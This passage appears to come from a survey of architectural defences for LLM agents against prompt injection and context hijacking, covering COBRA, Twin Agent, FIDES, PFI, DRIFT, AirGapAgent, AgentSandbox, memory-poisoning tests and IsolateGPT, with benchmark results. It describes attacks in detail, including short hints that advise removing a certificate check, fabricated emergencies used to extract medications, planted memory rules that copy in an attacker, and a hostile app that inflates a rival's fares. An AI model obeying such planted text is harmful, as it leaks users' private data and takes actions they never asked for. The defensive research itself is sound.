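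A planner that writes all its branches in advance has the same problem. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) measures it on 101 tasks for agents that operate websites and call tools, including bank transfers and changes to medicine doses. In one group of attacks, the attacker alters a single value in the request but leaves the action and destination as the user wanted. Separation alone gave almost no protection from false data. On the tasks that ordinary agents could run, attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an agent with no separation and 89.5% against one with a separate planner and processor.

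Their own system, COBRA, limits what each branch may do. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, the planner writes the program, and a further trusted model call lists the sites, tools and values that each branch may use. If neither the user's request nor a source that the plan authorises can supply a critical value, COBRA asks the user for it at this stage. Ordinary software then checks every outgoing network request, including those produced by clicks, so it doesn't have to infer what a click on the screen means.

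COBRA blocked every attack in the set and kept 97% of the utility of the plain two-model agent. Zingrillo and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the harmful action broke the limits in force at the time. The result therefore shows that the software enforces the limits, but it would not include attacks that do harm within badly chosen limits.

### Hints of a hundred characters

A fixed format works if the developer knows in advance what information the planner will need. When an agent repairs software, that information changes from step to step. The planner may need the name of a function at one point and the expected output of a test at another.

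Hu and colleagues argue that designs that plan first suit long tasks poorly for a similar reason. A software agent has to inspect files, run commands, see them fail and revise its guess about the cause, and a plan written beforehand cannot include what the agent learns along the way. Their alternative, Twin Agent, uses two nearly identical agents. The exploring agent reads the untrusted text but cannot take consequential actions, which are left to a safe agent that never reads that text. Before each step, the exploring agent may send the safe agent a short hint in ordinary language.

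Hints can be short because the exploring agent also sees everything the safe agent has done so far. It only has to supply what the safe agent is missing for its next step, much as video compression stores what has changed since the last frame. Let *π*ₑ be the exploring agent, *π*ₛ the safe agent, and *I*ₛ the safe agent's record. The hint *H* and the action are then

*H* = *π*ₑ(*T*, *U*, *I*ₛ)

*A* = *π*ₛ(*T*, *H*, *I*ₛ).

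Ideally, the hint would make the safe agent do what an undefended agent would have done in the same position, without exceeding a budget *b*:

minimise *D*(*π*ₛ(*T*, *H*, *I*ₛ), *π*(*T*, *U*, *I*ₛ)) over *H*, subject to Budget(*H*) ≤ *b*,

where *D* measures how much two actions differ. No part of the system solves this problem. Hu and colleagues prompt the exploring agent to send only missing, relevant information, and software truncates or blocks any hint over the limit. They also have a model screen each hint for signs of an attack, and warn the safe agent in its prompt that hints are untrusted.

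The design was tested on three sets of tasks: AgentDojo, SWE-bench-injected and DecodingTrust-Agent. SWE-bench-injected consists of 232 bug reports with planted instructions to write or delete a file. DecodingTrust-Agent simulates workplace tools, and the tests used 60 of its tasks in customer management and finance. Each hint could have up to 200 characters in AgentDojo and 100 in the other two.

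| Test | Model | Agent | Utility | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench-injected | GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| | | Split, no communication | 0% | 0% |
| | | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Undefended | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| | | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0% |
| | | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent | GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 95.0% | 10.0% |
| | | Twin Agent | 95.0% | 3.3% |
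| DecodingTrust-Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Undefended | 96.7% | 26.7% |
| | | Twin Agent | 93.3% | 3.3% |

Twin Agent fixed as many bugs as the undefended agent, at about twice the cost. Its AgentDojo score fell from 90.5% to 66.7% on the Slack tasks, but gains in travel and banking offset this in the overall score. The table also supports the argument about planning first less directly than it may seem to, because it doesn't measure how a plan-first design handles software repair. Hu and colleagues ran CaMeL only on AgentDojo, and the split agent that fixed no bugs could not communicate at all.

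Twin Agent's security depends on the assumption that an attack short enough to fit in a hint won't work on the model. Hu and colleagues infer this from their observation that attacks on the latest models tend to be long. But a short hint can still carry a fairly large amount of information. A hundred keyboard characters can hold about 650 bits, compared with 1.6 for a choice of three words, and the exploring agent can send a new hint at every step.

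To test the assumption, they had a model write hints meant to make the safe agent carry out a harmful command, and revise them up to 100 times. They then planted an instruction in the bug report telling the exploring agent to copy the best of these hints word for word. The exploring agent obeyed every time. The safe agent resisted all the hints when it had to respond to a single one, but over complete tasks it carried out the attack in 11 of 232 cases, or 4.7%. When they ran those 11 cases five more times each, none of the attacks succeeded. Some risk remains, since an attacker can file more than one bug report.

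Both planted attacks contained requests unrelated to the bug. An attacker could instead file a false report that leads to a hint like "Login fails because of the certificate check in client.py; the fix is to remove it". This hint fits in a hundred characters and looks like ordinary debugging advice. The safe agent can compare hints with the code, and often did in the tests, but here it would find a certificate check in client.py, as described.

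Hu and colleagues acknowledge that Twin Agent offers no formal guarantee and that stronger attacks might defeat it. This is a loss compared with f-secure, whose proof about the plan holds however easily its models can be manipulated. In Twin Agent, the model that acts reads text an attacker may have written, so its resistance to manipulation matters again. Hu and colleagues also varied the character limit between 50 and 200, and both utility and attack success rose with it.

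### Reading the text and giving up tools

FIDES, a Microsoft system, lets the planner read any untrusted text in full, but the planner can then no longer take consequential actions. FIDES attaches two labels to every piece of data (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). The integrity label is **T** (trusted) or **U** (untrusted). The confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data.

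The labels form a lattice, so any two have a join, written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. For integrity, **U** is more restrictive than **T**, so **T** ⊔ **U** = **U**. For confidentiality, the join is the set of people who appear in both labels. If Ann and Bob may read one document, and Bob and Carol may read another, only Bob may read a summary of the two.

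One rule propagates the labels. If *z* derives from *x* and *y*, then

label(*z*) = label(*x*) ⊔ label(*y*).

FIDES labels a model's output with the join of the labels on everything in the model's context, because any part of the context could have influenced the output. Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy. A typical policy allows a consequential call only if the decision to make it is labeled **T**. Another allows the agent to send data only to people who may read it.

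Suppose the user asks the assistant to summarise the morning's messages and email the summary to her manager. One message contains the stranger's paragraph about the tax return. Suppose also that the planner opens the messages itself.

| Step | Integrity of the planner's context | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| The planner reads the request | **T** | |
| The planner fetches the messages | **T** | Stores their text in a variable labelled **U** |
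| The planner opens the variable | **T** ⊔ **U** = **U** | Adds the text to the context |
| The planner obeys the stranger and tries to email the tax return | **U** | Blocks the call, because the policy requires **T** |

The policy would now block the email to the manager as well, because the software cannot determine which of the two the stranger wanted. To complete the task, the planner has to leave the variable closed, have the processor write the summary into a second variable, and email that. The planner's context then stays **T**. The policy can require a trusted recipient and accept an untrusted body, so it allows the email.

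Withdrawing an agent's tools after it reads untrusted content is close to a rule that Dongol proved secure against leaks. If the runtime permanently withdraws every tool that a planted instruction could call, and does so no later than the agent's first untrusted read, any plan is secure by Dongol's standard. The proof assumes that each planted instruction triggers a single call and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. FIDES itself guarantees that private data does not flow directly into places where an attacker can read it, but an attacker who watches which tools the agent calls may still be able to infer something about that data.

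FIDES also lets the processor return restricted answers to the planner. Costa and colleagues add a value's type to its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted boolean but reject an untrusted string. If the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting request in her mail, the planner first asks the processor for a boolean that indicates whether there is one. If there is, the planner has the processor extract the details into a variable that goes straight to the calendar. They left the software that enforces these types out of their evaluation because few AgentDojo tasks need it.

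With GPT-4o and the policies in force, no real attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Without the policies, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES and 152 against an ordinary agent. The policies reduced the share of banking tasks the ordinary agent completed from 98.8% to 37.5%. FIDES completed 52.5% under the same policies. Averaged over the four settings, FIDES's completion rate under the policies was 8 percentage points higher than the ordinary agent's, and 16 points higher with o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering.

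In one banking task, the user asks the agent to change the password if there has been a suspicious transaction. FIDES showed the planner the amounts and dates but hid the descriptions. Based only on a large amount, the planner decided that a transaction was suspicious and changed the password, which the test counted as a success.

Costa and colleagues also sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right sequence of calls depends on what the agent reads. It does in 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks, but in about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks. A design can therefore do well on office and travel tasks even if its processor sends almost nothing back to the planner.

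### Asking the user to vouch for the text

A person can also decide when the planner may read and act on untrusted text. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) adds this option to FIDES in a system called Prudentia. If an email lists ten tasks that each need a consequential call, a planner that opens the email must get approval ten times. Prudentia can instead ask the user once to endorse the email, which changes its label from **U** to **T**. It also gives the planner the labels and policies, and requires it to justify opening a variable before it does.

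With o4-mini, Prudentia completed 73.2% of AgentDojo's tasks and needed 19.2 approvals in total, while FIDES completed 75.7% and needed 36.8. With o3-mini and no approvals, Prudentia completed 59.1% and FIDES 50.1%. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people approve what is harmless and stop what isn't. Endorsement takes more care than approving a single call, because a user who overlooks one planted line in a long email has endorsed that line too.

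Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI) relies even more on the user's approval. Kim and colleagues split the agent into a trusted and an untrusted agent and give them different access tokens, the credentials that services such as Google Drive require. The trusted agent's token gives access to everything the user has permitted, while the untrusted agent's gives access to nothing by default, although a developer can allow it harmless tools such as web search. The trusted agent receives untrusted results and the untrusted agent's answers only as placeholders, as in the Dual LLM pattern.

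PFI checks both data flow and control flow between the agents. The data check alerts the user whenever a placeholder appears in the final answer or in a tool call that the untrusted agent could not make. For example, if the user asks for a news summary by email, the alert shows the text and the websites it came from, so the user may notice a phishing link. The control check applies when the trusted agent tries to follow instructions in the untrusted text, such as an installation guide. If the user confirms that she fully trusts the text, it enters the trusted agent's context unchanged. Both checks follow fixed rules, so an attacker cannot write text that makes the software skip an alert.

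With GPT-4o, PFI completed 61.9% of AgentDojo's tasks without any attack on them succeeding, compared with 12.4% for an undefended agent. Kim and colleagues had added attacks that use false data to the test set. PFI stopped all the attacks, but Kim and colleagues counted every alert as a stopped attack, so this result holds only if the user refuses each malicious request. They acknowledge that real users may lack the expertise to judge the requests or may approve everything for convenience. PFI raised 1.49 alerts per task, compared with 4.11 for an agent that asks before every call.

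PFI failed some tasks that the undefended agent completed. About three quarters of these failures happened because the planner misused the placeholders or wrote poor questions for the untrusted agent, so better models may recover some of the loss. PFI took 63% longer than the undefended agent on AgentDojo. On a set of shell tasks it took more than three times as long, partly because the trusted agent couldn't find out why the untrusted agent had failed and kept trying new commands. Kim and colleagues suggest letting the untrusted agent return one of a few predefined error messages, which would be a small typed channel like the kind Jacob and colleagues use.

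### Letting the plan change

*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lets nearly all of the untrusted text through and relies on checks. Before the agent reads anything, a planner lists the tools the request needs, in order, with a checklist for each tool's arguments. If the user wants a flight from Paris to London, the checklist rules out booking one from London to New York. The agent then works in an ordinary loop. Before it reads each tool result, a model called the isolator looks for instructions that conflict with the user's request, and software removes them.

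The agent may depart from the plan, but a component called the validator classifies each new call. It allows calls that only read data. If a call would change data or contact someone outside, a model judges whether it fits what the user asked for. The validator adds the call to the plan if it fits; otherwise, the agent has to ask the user. Li and colleagues counted every such question as a refusal, so their results don't depend on a careful user.

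They added the components one at a time and measured each version on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini.

| Version | Utility | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended agent | 63.6% | 30.7% |
| With a fixed plan | 43.2% | 2.1% |
| With a plan that can change | 58.5% | 5.4% |
| With a plan that can change and the isolator | 57.3% | 1.4% |
| With the isolator alone | 61.5% | 9.0% |

Allowing the plan to change recovered about 15 of the 20 percentage points of utility lost with the fixed plan, but more than doubled the attack success rate. Adding the isolator then reduced that rate below the fixed plan's and lowered utility by about one point.

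DRIFT's isolator and its judgement of new calls both depend on models that an attacker may be able to fool. Li and colleagues wrote attacks against the isolator and also had a model optimise some, but the success rate rose only to about 2%. A separate weakness is that DRIFT, like IPIGuard, automatically allows new calls that only read data, even though opening a web address can give away private data.

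Li and colleagues also found some support for the view that fixed plans suit long tasks poorly. Agents with fixed and changeable plans did about equally well on AgentDojo tasks of one or two steps. From three steps on, the success rate dropped sharply with fixed plans but stayed stable with changeable ones. On AgentDyn, a harder set of open-ended tasks from some of the same researchers, CaMeL completed no tasks. DRIFT struck the best balance of the defences the researchers tried there, but they describe all the results as poor.

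## Memory minimisation: withholding data the task does not need

Splitting an agent into a planner and a processor mostly limits which tools a manipulated component can call. Memory minimisation applies the same kind of vertical split to stored data. A trusted minimiser gives the component that deals with outsiders only the data the task needs, so an outsider who takes over that component finds little to steal.

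Memory minimisation suits agents that speak on a user's behalf. An assistant that books medical appointments has to disclose some health information, so a designer cannot simply stop it from sending personal data.

### How AirGapAgent splits the agent

Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *AirGapAgent*, describe an attack on such assistants, which they call context hijacking, and a design that limits what it can steal. They represent the user's data as a set of named fields with values,

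*U* = {(*k*₁, *v*₁), …, (*k*ₙ, *v*ₙ)},

for example (allergies, peanuts). The user gives the agent a task *t*ₚ that involves a third party *p*, and the third party asks a question *q*. The task and the question form the context, *c* = (*q*, *t*ₚ). Whether the agent should share a value depends on *c*, since a doctor may need to know the user's medications and a restaurant does not.

An undefended agent is a single model *A* that holds all the data and judges each question itself:

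answer = *A*(*q*, *t*ₚ, *U*).

A hijacker replaces *q* with *q*\*, a question that includes an invented story, so that the model acts as if it were in a more permissive context *c*\*. In one of the paper's examples, the restaurant announces an alien invasion and says the user must reveal her age to save the Earth.

Bagdasarian and colleagues argue that it is harder to train a model to resist this attack than to resist ordinary attempts to make it misbehave. A model can learn never to explain how to build a bomb, but it can't learn never to reveal someone's medications, because some contexts call for it. The attacker only has to persuade the model that it is in one of those contexts.

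AirGapAgent therefore chooses the data before the third party has said anything. The choice rests on a base context *c*₀ = (*t*ₚ, *U*), which leaves out *q*. A minimiser *M* selects the fields that the task needs, and the conversation agent receives only those:

*U*ₘᵢₙ = *M*(*t*ₚ, *U*)

answer = *A*(*q*, *t*ₚ, *U*ₘᵢₙ).

Both components are language models with different prompts, and both follow a privacy directive, such as an instruction to share only what the goal requires.

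The limit on a hijack follows from these two equations. The attacker controls *q*, but *q* does not appear in the first equation, so nothing the attacker writes can change *U*ₘᵢₙ. If a second user has different data *U*′ but the same minimised set, the conversation agent receives identical inputs for both users for any *q*\*, so its answers cannot help the attacker tell them apart. Even a fully hijacked conversation agent can therefore reveal nothing beyond what *U*ₘᵢₙ reveals. The same argument covers a long conversation, provided that nothing the third party writes reaches the minimiser.

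The name comes from computer networks that are not connected, so someone has to carry data between them by hand. The user has that role here. If the third party asks for a field outside *U*ₘᵢₙ, the agent can pass the request to the user, who may approve that one field.

### A restaurant booking

Suppose a user asks her assistant to book a table for dinner, and the assistant has twelve facts about her.

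| Field | Value | Passed to the conversation agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Dana Cole | Yes |
| Phone number | 555 0142 | Yes |
| Allergies | Peanuts | Yes |
| Diet | Kosher | Yes |
| Email address | dana.cole@example.com | No |
| Age | 34 | No |
| Home address | 12 Oak Street | No |
| Social security number | On file | No |
| Medications | Sertraline | No |
| Mental health | Anxiety | No |
| Relationship status | Divorced | No |
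| Religious beliefs | Jewish | No |

An honest restaurant asks for a name and a phone number and gets both. A dishonest one claims that a guest has collapsed and that a doctor on the line urgently needs a list of Dana's medications. If this story tricks an undefended agent, the agent reveals "sertraline". The story may also trick AirGapAgent's conversation agent, but that agent has no medication data to reveal, so the restaurant can get at most the first four rows.

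### Tests on 2024 models

Bagdasarian and colleagues used Gemini Ultra to generate 20 fictional people with 26 fields each. They wrote eight scenarios, including booking a table, attending a job interview and asking for film recommendations. Gemini Ultra also labelled which fields were appropriate to share in each scenario, and the researchers checked the labels by hand. The results below come from an easier subset of 20 fields and six scenarios, in which the agent answered multiple-choice questions. Utility is the share of appropriate questions the agent answered correctly, and protection is the share of private items it did not reveal.

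| Model | Utility, no attack, without and with the split | Protection, no attack, without and with the split | Protection under hijacking, without and with the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra 1.0 | 98.9%, 88.7% | 94.4%, 97.2% | 45.2%, 96.7% |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 74.1%, 65.5% | 95.7%, 97.6% | 37.6%, 92.0% |
| GPT-4 | 79.6%, 78.9% | 93.8%, 97.0% | 31.4%, 86.8% |
| Mistral Large | 87.1%, 83.2% | 88.9%, 95.7% | 34.8%, 90.9% |

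A single hijacking question extracted more than half of the private items from every undefended agent. The split prevented most of this leakage but reduced utility by one to ten percentage points. On the full set of 26 fields and eight scenarios, the split raised Gemini Ultra's protection under hijacking from 33.1% to 93.2%.

These models are long out of date, and a current one would probably not be fooled by the alien invasion scenario. The choice of model affects how well the data is minimised, but with any model, a hijacked agent can leak only the data it was given.

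When the agents answered in their own words, AirGapAgent's protection under hijacking fell from 93.2% to 84.2%. Some of that drop comes from the scoring, which counted only an explicit refusal as protection. For example, the minimiser withheld pet ownership every time the task didn't call for it, but the agent refused only 30% of the questions about pets. When it did answer, it had no data to leak, so it presumably made something up, which protects the user's privacy but misinforms whoever asked.

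### AgentSandbox

AirGapAgent covers one conversation, but a personal assistant also has to bring results back and remember some of them for the next task. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentSandbox, a design that adds a return path for those results.

A persistent agent keeps the user's long-term profile and never deals with outside services itself. For each request, a data minimiser selects the part of the profile the task needs and gives it to an ephemeral agent, a fresh model instance created for that one task. The ephemeral agent talks to outside services through a firewall, which uses fixed rules to check the format and content of messages in both directions. A response filter then inspects the result before the persistent agent reads it, and the system discards the ephemeral agent. Instructions planted during a flight search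 therefore don't stay in the context of an agent that later handles the user's banking.

The return path raises the question of how much an exposed component may send to a trusted one, which AirGapAgent avoids. If the response filter lets through a sentence that the attacker wrote, the persistent agent reads it while it has access to the whole profile.

Zhang and colleagues also try to spare users from writing data-sharing rules. A policy engine generates new prompts for the minimiser, the ephemeral agent and the filter, runs tasks with them, scores the outcomes for usefulness and privacy, and keeps the best set.

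AgentSandbox was tested on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and compared with alternatives including a simple tool filter, in which a model picks the necessary tools before the agent starts.

| Defence | Utility, no attack | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 58.8% | 44.4% |
| Tool filter | 71.2% | 60.1% | 8.9% |
| AgentSandbox | 82.0% | 65.0% | 4.3% |

The figures are averages over the four settings. The paper's text gives 58.84% as the undefended agent's attack success rate, but that number is its utility under attack. AgentSandbox did worst in travel, where 7.1% of attacks succeeded, and best in the office workspace, where 0.8% did. In the workspace it completed 70.0% of tasks, compared with 77.5% for the undefended agent.

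This is good evidence for the whole package, but not for withholding data in particular. Zhang and colleagues did not test a version without the minimiser. Their prompt for it mainly covers which tools to allow and with what restrictions, and it lists the user's profile last. In the one successful defence they print, the user asks how much she spent in March, and a planted instruction in a bank record leads the agent to try to send money. The software blocks the payment because the policy for this request does not permit the payment tool, so stopping the attack did not require withholding any personal data.

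### When the minimiser misjudges the task

A hijacked conversation agent tends to reveal any data it has, so protection under attack roughly equals the minimiser's accuracy. On AirGapAgent's full test set, the minimiser withheld 90% of the items the task didn't need, and overall protection was 93%.

The minimiser's error rate varied by type of data. It never passed on a social security number, a medication or a religious belief that the task did not call for. But it withheld the user's weekly hours of exercise only 40% of the time, her age 50%, her name 63% and her disabilities 76%. The opposite error, withholding data that the conversation agent needs for the task, reduces utility.

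Vague requests make it much harder to choose which data to withhold. Bagdasarian and colleagues repeated the test with only a broad description of each task, such as "recommendations" instead of a request for a film to watch tonight. With no attacker involved, the share of private items that the minimiser kept out fell from 89.6% to 56.9% on average, and from 94.3% to 34.8% for film recommendations. People often give assistants vague requests, so this is probably a more serious problem in practice than an elaborate hijack.

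Newer models also misjudge what a task needs. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, studied 533 messages to chatbots rather than an agent's stored data. For each message, they searched for the smallest disclosure that still produced a good answer. The search starts with every personal detail deleted, or made vaguer where deletion would spoil the answer, then restores details step by step until the answer is good enough. With GPT-5 answering ordinary chat requests, 85.7% of the personal details could be deleted, 8.6% could be made vaguer ("a city in the US" for New York), and 5.7% had to stay.

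Nine models, including GPT-5, then had to make the same choices in one go, without searching. Most of their predictions disclosed more than the minimum the search had found for GPT-5. The models tended to make details vaguer when they could have deleted them, despite being told in the prompt that deletion protects more.

The minimum also depended on which model would use the data. For the smallest model tested, which has half a billion parameters, only 19.3% of the details in chat requests could be removed. A minimiser therefore has to predict which details another model needs, and it can't determine this from the meaning of the task alone. The search avoids having to predict this by using trial and error. An agent dealing with a real restaurant can't do that, because it would have to repeat the booking with a little more information each time.

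Alternatively, ordinary code can make the decision instead of the model. FIDES gives each item a confidentiality label listing who may read it and enforces that limit in code, but someone has to set the labels correctly for every item and every recipient.

### When the needed data is sensitive

Minimisation does not protect data that the task needs. If a user asks her assistant to answer a doctor's questions before an appointment, the minimised set contains much of her medical history, and the recipient can obtain all of it, even if the recipient is a thief who has set up a fake clinic. The design relies on the user's description of the task, including her choice of whom to contact.

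Harmless fields can also reveal withheld ones. In the booking example, the minimiser held back Dana's religion but passed on her kosher diet. Bagdasarian and colleagues mention email addresses of the form firstname.lastname, from which a model can guess a name, gender or ethnicity. The bound on a hijack still holds, but it limits the attacker to what *U*ₘᵢₙ implies, which can be considerably more than the fields it lists. A minimiser that judges fields one at a time, as AirGapAgent's prompt instructs, cannot easily detect such inferences.

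When the agent only has to copy a value, such as a card number, the designer can do better by giving the conversation agent an opaque variable that software fills in only for approved recipients. In a survey that covers several open-source web agents, Kim and colleagues report that some already handle passwords and similar secrets this way. An opaque variable doesn't help when the agent has to reason about the value, for example to explain an allergy to a waiter.

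### When the task changes

A minimiser that runs only once, at the start, may withhold data that the task later turns out to need. For example, a patient's request may mention only a sore knee, but the doctor's office may reasonably ask about her exercise habits. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists this among the open problems of data minimisation: how to grant an agent minimal access, without burdening the user, when nobody yet knows exactly what data it will need.

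Rerunning the minimiser with the new question would make *U*ₘᵢₙ depend on *q*, so a hijacker could tell the minimiser the story about the collapsed guest. AirGapAgent instead asks the user, which preserves the separation, but frequent requests invite careless approval, as CaMeL's false alarms do. If the request includes the third party's explanation, she also has to judge the story that fooled the model, and it may fool her too because context hijacking resembles phishing.

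A narrower channel would help with the second drawback. The conversation agent could return only the name of the requested field, chosen from a fixed list, as Jacob and colleagues do when they restrict a processor's answers. The user would then see the question "Share your medications with this restaurant?" without an explanation. She might still approve the request, and she would lose genuine explanations too.

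### When an attacker can write to the memory

AirGapAgent treats *U* as trusted, which is reasonable for a form the user filled in herself. But Bagdasarian and colleagues say that *U* could in principle hold all of a user's emails and documents, and strangers write many of those. An agent that saves notes for later may also save a stranger's instructions among them.

In *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (May 2026, corrected October 2026), Leong tested attacks of this kind on agents with a long-term memory, a searchable document store and an email tool. An attacker had placed documents in the store that led the agent to save a rule in its memory. The software then wiped the conversation, and two unrelated sessions followed. In a fourth session, the user asked for a routine status email, and the attack succeeded if the agent also sent the email to the attacker.

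Leong compared six defences on nine open-weight models, running each combination 40 times. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 88.6% of runs. Filters on the user's messages made no difference, because the attacker's text never passed through them. Extra security rules in the prompt lowered the rate only to 77.8%. Removing the tool that reads values from memory lowered it to zero in eight of the nine models.

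Removing the memory tool had the opposite effect on the ninth model. With the tool, the model drafted the email but never sent it to the attacker. Without it, the model searched the document store, found the original documents, rebuilt the rule from them and sent the email in all 40 runs. This result did not recur after a restart, so it is weak evidence by itself. But three larger models on a cloud service also rebuilt the rule from the original documents, and the attack still succeeded in 32.5%, 55% and 97.5% of their runs without the memory tool.

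In a further test on two OpenAI models, Leong removed the memory tool for the last session only. GPT-4.1-mini never leaked, but GPT-5.1 leaked in 74 of 99 runs, each time after searching the documents. With the search tool also removed, neither model leaked in any of 905 runs. Leaving the memory tool in place but making it report that it had found nothing also prevented leaks, and neither model then searched the documents. These runs took place before a bug in how the agents saved text was fixed, so the exact rates are uncertain, but it is clear from the tool-call records that GPT-5.1 searched the documents when it had no memory tool.

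Withholding data from a component requires closing every route by which the component could reach that data. A minimiser that trims the user's profile achieves little if the exposed agent can search the emails the profile was compiled from. Separate storage makes these routes easier to close, which is one reason to give each application its own memory, as IsolateGPT does.

Removing memory altogether is also a blunt form of minimisation. Leong did not measure how much this impairs performance on tasks that need the memory. Under attack, one model stopped writing the status email once it could list its notes but not read them.

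A planted rule can also lie dormant. Leong ran the attack on 29 hosted versions of commercial models. GPT-5.4 saved the rule in all 40 runs. When the user asked only for a draft, it sent no email and so leaked nothing. When the user supplied the content and asked it to send the email, it copied in the attacker in 20 of 20 runs. Discarding the agent after each task, as AgentSandbox does, would not remove a rule that had already reached the long-term store. The response filter would then be the only remaining defence. Small models used as filters missed the main planted document every time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged it in 50 of 50 trials and raised no false alarms on ten harmless documents. These detection results cover only one planted document, which was not written to evade the filters.

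Leong also tried a defence closer to minimisation. The agent keeps its memory tool, but software deletes forwarding instructions from each recalled note, along with any email address the user has not mentioned in the current message. On the three models where the result was reliable, this cut the attack's success rate from 100% to zero with the memory still in use. The software looks for fixed patterns, so an attacker could evade it by disguising the address. It also does not check what the agent finds by searching the documents.

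## One isolated agent per application

IsolateGPT (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) separates an assistant's applications much as a phone does. Each application gets its own language model instance, memory and process, so what one application reads does not enter another's context directly. The system is designed for assistants like ChatGPT that run applications from outside developers. Such an application consists of a description in ordinary language and, usually, some functions that the model can call. In the shared design it replaces, one context holds the descriptions and results of every application.

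Wu, Roesner and colleagues consider two kinds of attacker: a developer who gets the user to install a hostile application, and an outsider who plants text that a harmless application reads. They also want to prevent accidents in which a model misreads a vague instruction.

### A request from start to finish

The system has one hub, which is the mediator, and one isolated agent, called a spoke, for each application. The hub contains a planner, a memory and an operator. The planner is a language model, and the operator is ordinary code. Each spoke contains its application and its own model, memory and operator.

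Suppose the user asks for a summary of the morning's messages.

1. The hub's operator gives the request to the planner, together with earlier conversations and the descriptions of the available applications.
2. The planner chooses the main application, here email, and lists any others that may have to help. If several applications could do the job, the user picks one.
3. The hub looks in its memory for data that the application needs, and asks the user for permission to share it.
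4. The operator starts the email spoke and passes it the request and the approved data.
5. The spoke's model makes its own plan, fetches the messages and writes the summary. If it needs more data about the user, it has to go back to the hub, which shows her the data before sharing it.
6. The spoke's operator returns the summary to the hub's operator, which displays it.

The operators are ordinary code because they constantly handle text from untrusted applications. If a model routed the messages, an instruction inside a message could cause the model to send it somewhere else. Code can pass the text along without interpreting it.

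The planner must be a model because it interprets what the user wants. Wu, Roesner and colleagues therefore try to keep untrusted text away from it, and assume that someone has reviewed the application descriptions it reads. This puts a small vertical split inside a horizontal design. It is also a weak point, and *ACE* (2025) describes three attacks on the hub.

The operating system restricts which system calls each process can make, limits its memory and processor time, and lets each application contact only its own internet domain. Even if an attacker fully controls a spoke's model, the model has no direct way to read another spoke's memory.

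### How two applications exchange data

Some requests, such as "Email John Doe the annual report from my drive," need more than one application. The planner makes email the main application and lists the drive as a helper. The email spoke can't contact the drive spoke directly. It receives a list of functions that applications in the store offer. The list doesn't show which applications the user has installed, because a hostile application could use that information to identify the user.

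The spokes then exchange messages through the hub. The formats in this example are simplified.

| Message | Content | Does the user have to consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Email operator to hub | A request for the function "retrieve file" | Yes |
| Hub to email operator | A temporary identifier for the other spoke, and the formats for the request and the response | No |
| Email operator to hub | The identifier, the function and the file name | Yes |
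| Hub to drive operator | The same request | No |
| Drive operator to hub | The file | Yes |
| Hub to email operator | The same file | No |

Each application's developer declares the formats in advance. The operators check every message against them and drop any that don't match. The temporary identifiers also stop an application from faking an exchange that the hub never set up.

How much a message format protects an agent depends on what the format allows. Code can check that a message is a date or an integer, as it can for the typed answers that Jacob and colleagues let a processor return. But many exchanges need free text, which may contain an injection. Wu, Roesner and colleagues know of no reliable way to detect injections automatically, so they ask the user to screen these messages.

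The hub helps her by comparing each request with the plan it made before any application ran. If the email spoke requests a file from the drive and the plan didn't include the drive, the permission dialog warns her that the request is unexpected. An attacker who controls only the email spoke can't easily remove this warning, because the hub makes the comparison.

Without standing permissions, the report could take five approvals: one to share data with the email spoke, three for the exchange, and one to send the email. The user can reduce this number by allowing an exchange for the current session or permanently, instead of just once. She can't give permanent permission for irreversible actions, such as sending an email or buying something. Applications can declare which of their actions are irreversible, and reviewers can add others, but the restriction doesn't cover irreversible actions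 that neither has listed.

### The stolen file and the inflated fare

Wu, Roesner and colleagues built a shared system, VanillaGPT, with the same features but no isolation, and ran both systems through the same cases. In one case, similar to the tax return example, they connected Gmail and Google Drive and sent an email with instructions for the assistant to find a sensitive document, email it to the attacker, and delete both messages. VanillaGPT did all of this, which left no trace of the theft in the user's mailbox.

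In IsolateGPT, the instructions reached only the email spoke. To get the document, that spoke had to send a request through the hub, whose plan for summarising an email did not include the drive. The user saw a warning and refused, so the attack failed. If she had permanently allowed the two applications to work together, the document would have reached the email spoke, and the only barrier left would have been the need for her to approve the outgoing email.

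The second case involves two ride-sharing applications, Metro Hail and Quick Ride. Quick Ride's developer has added an instruction to raise every fare from Metro Hail by $10. Suppose a trip costs $20 with Metro Hail and $25 with Quick Ride, and the user asks for the cheaper ride. In the shared system, one model reads both descriptions and both fares. It follows Quick Ride's instruction, reports Metro Hail's fare as $30, and recommends Quick Ride.

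IsolateGPT runs each application in its own spoke. The planner produces a plan in which neither application needs data from the other, so the hub doesn't connect their spokes. Each spoke sends its fare to a third spoke, which has a model but no application and compares the two fares. The instruction in Quick Ride's description has no effect because only the model in Quick Ride's spoke reads that description.

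This protection depends on the format of the data the third spoke receives. If each fare arrives as a number, Quick Ride can't pass on its instruction. If the format allows a sentence, Quick Ride could claim that Metro Hail adds a $10 surcharge, and the user or the model comparing the fares would have to notice that the claim is false. Isolation also doesn't stop Quick Ride from misreporting its own fare.

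### Harm without an attacker

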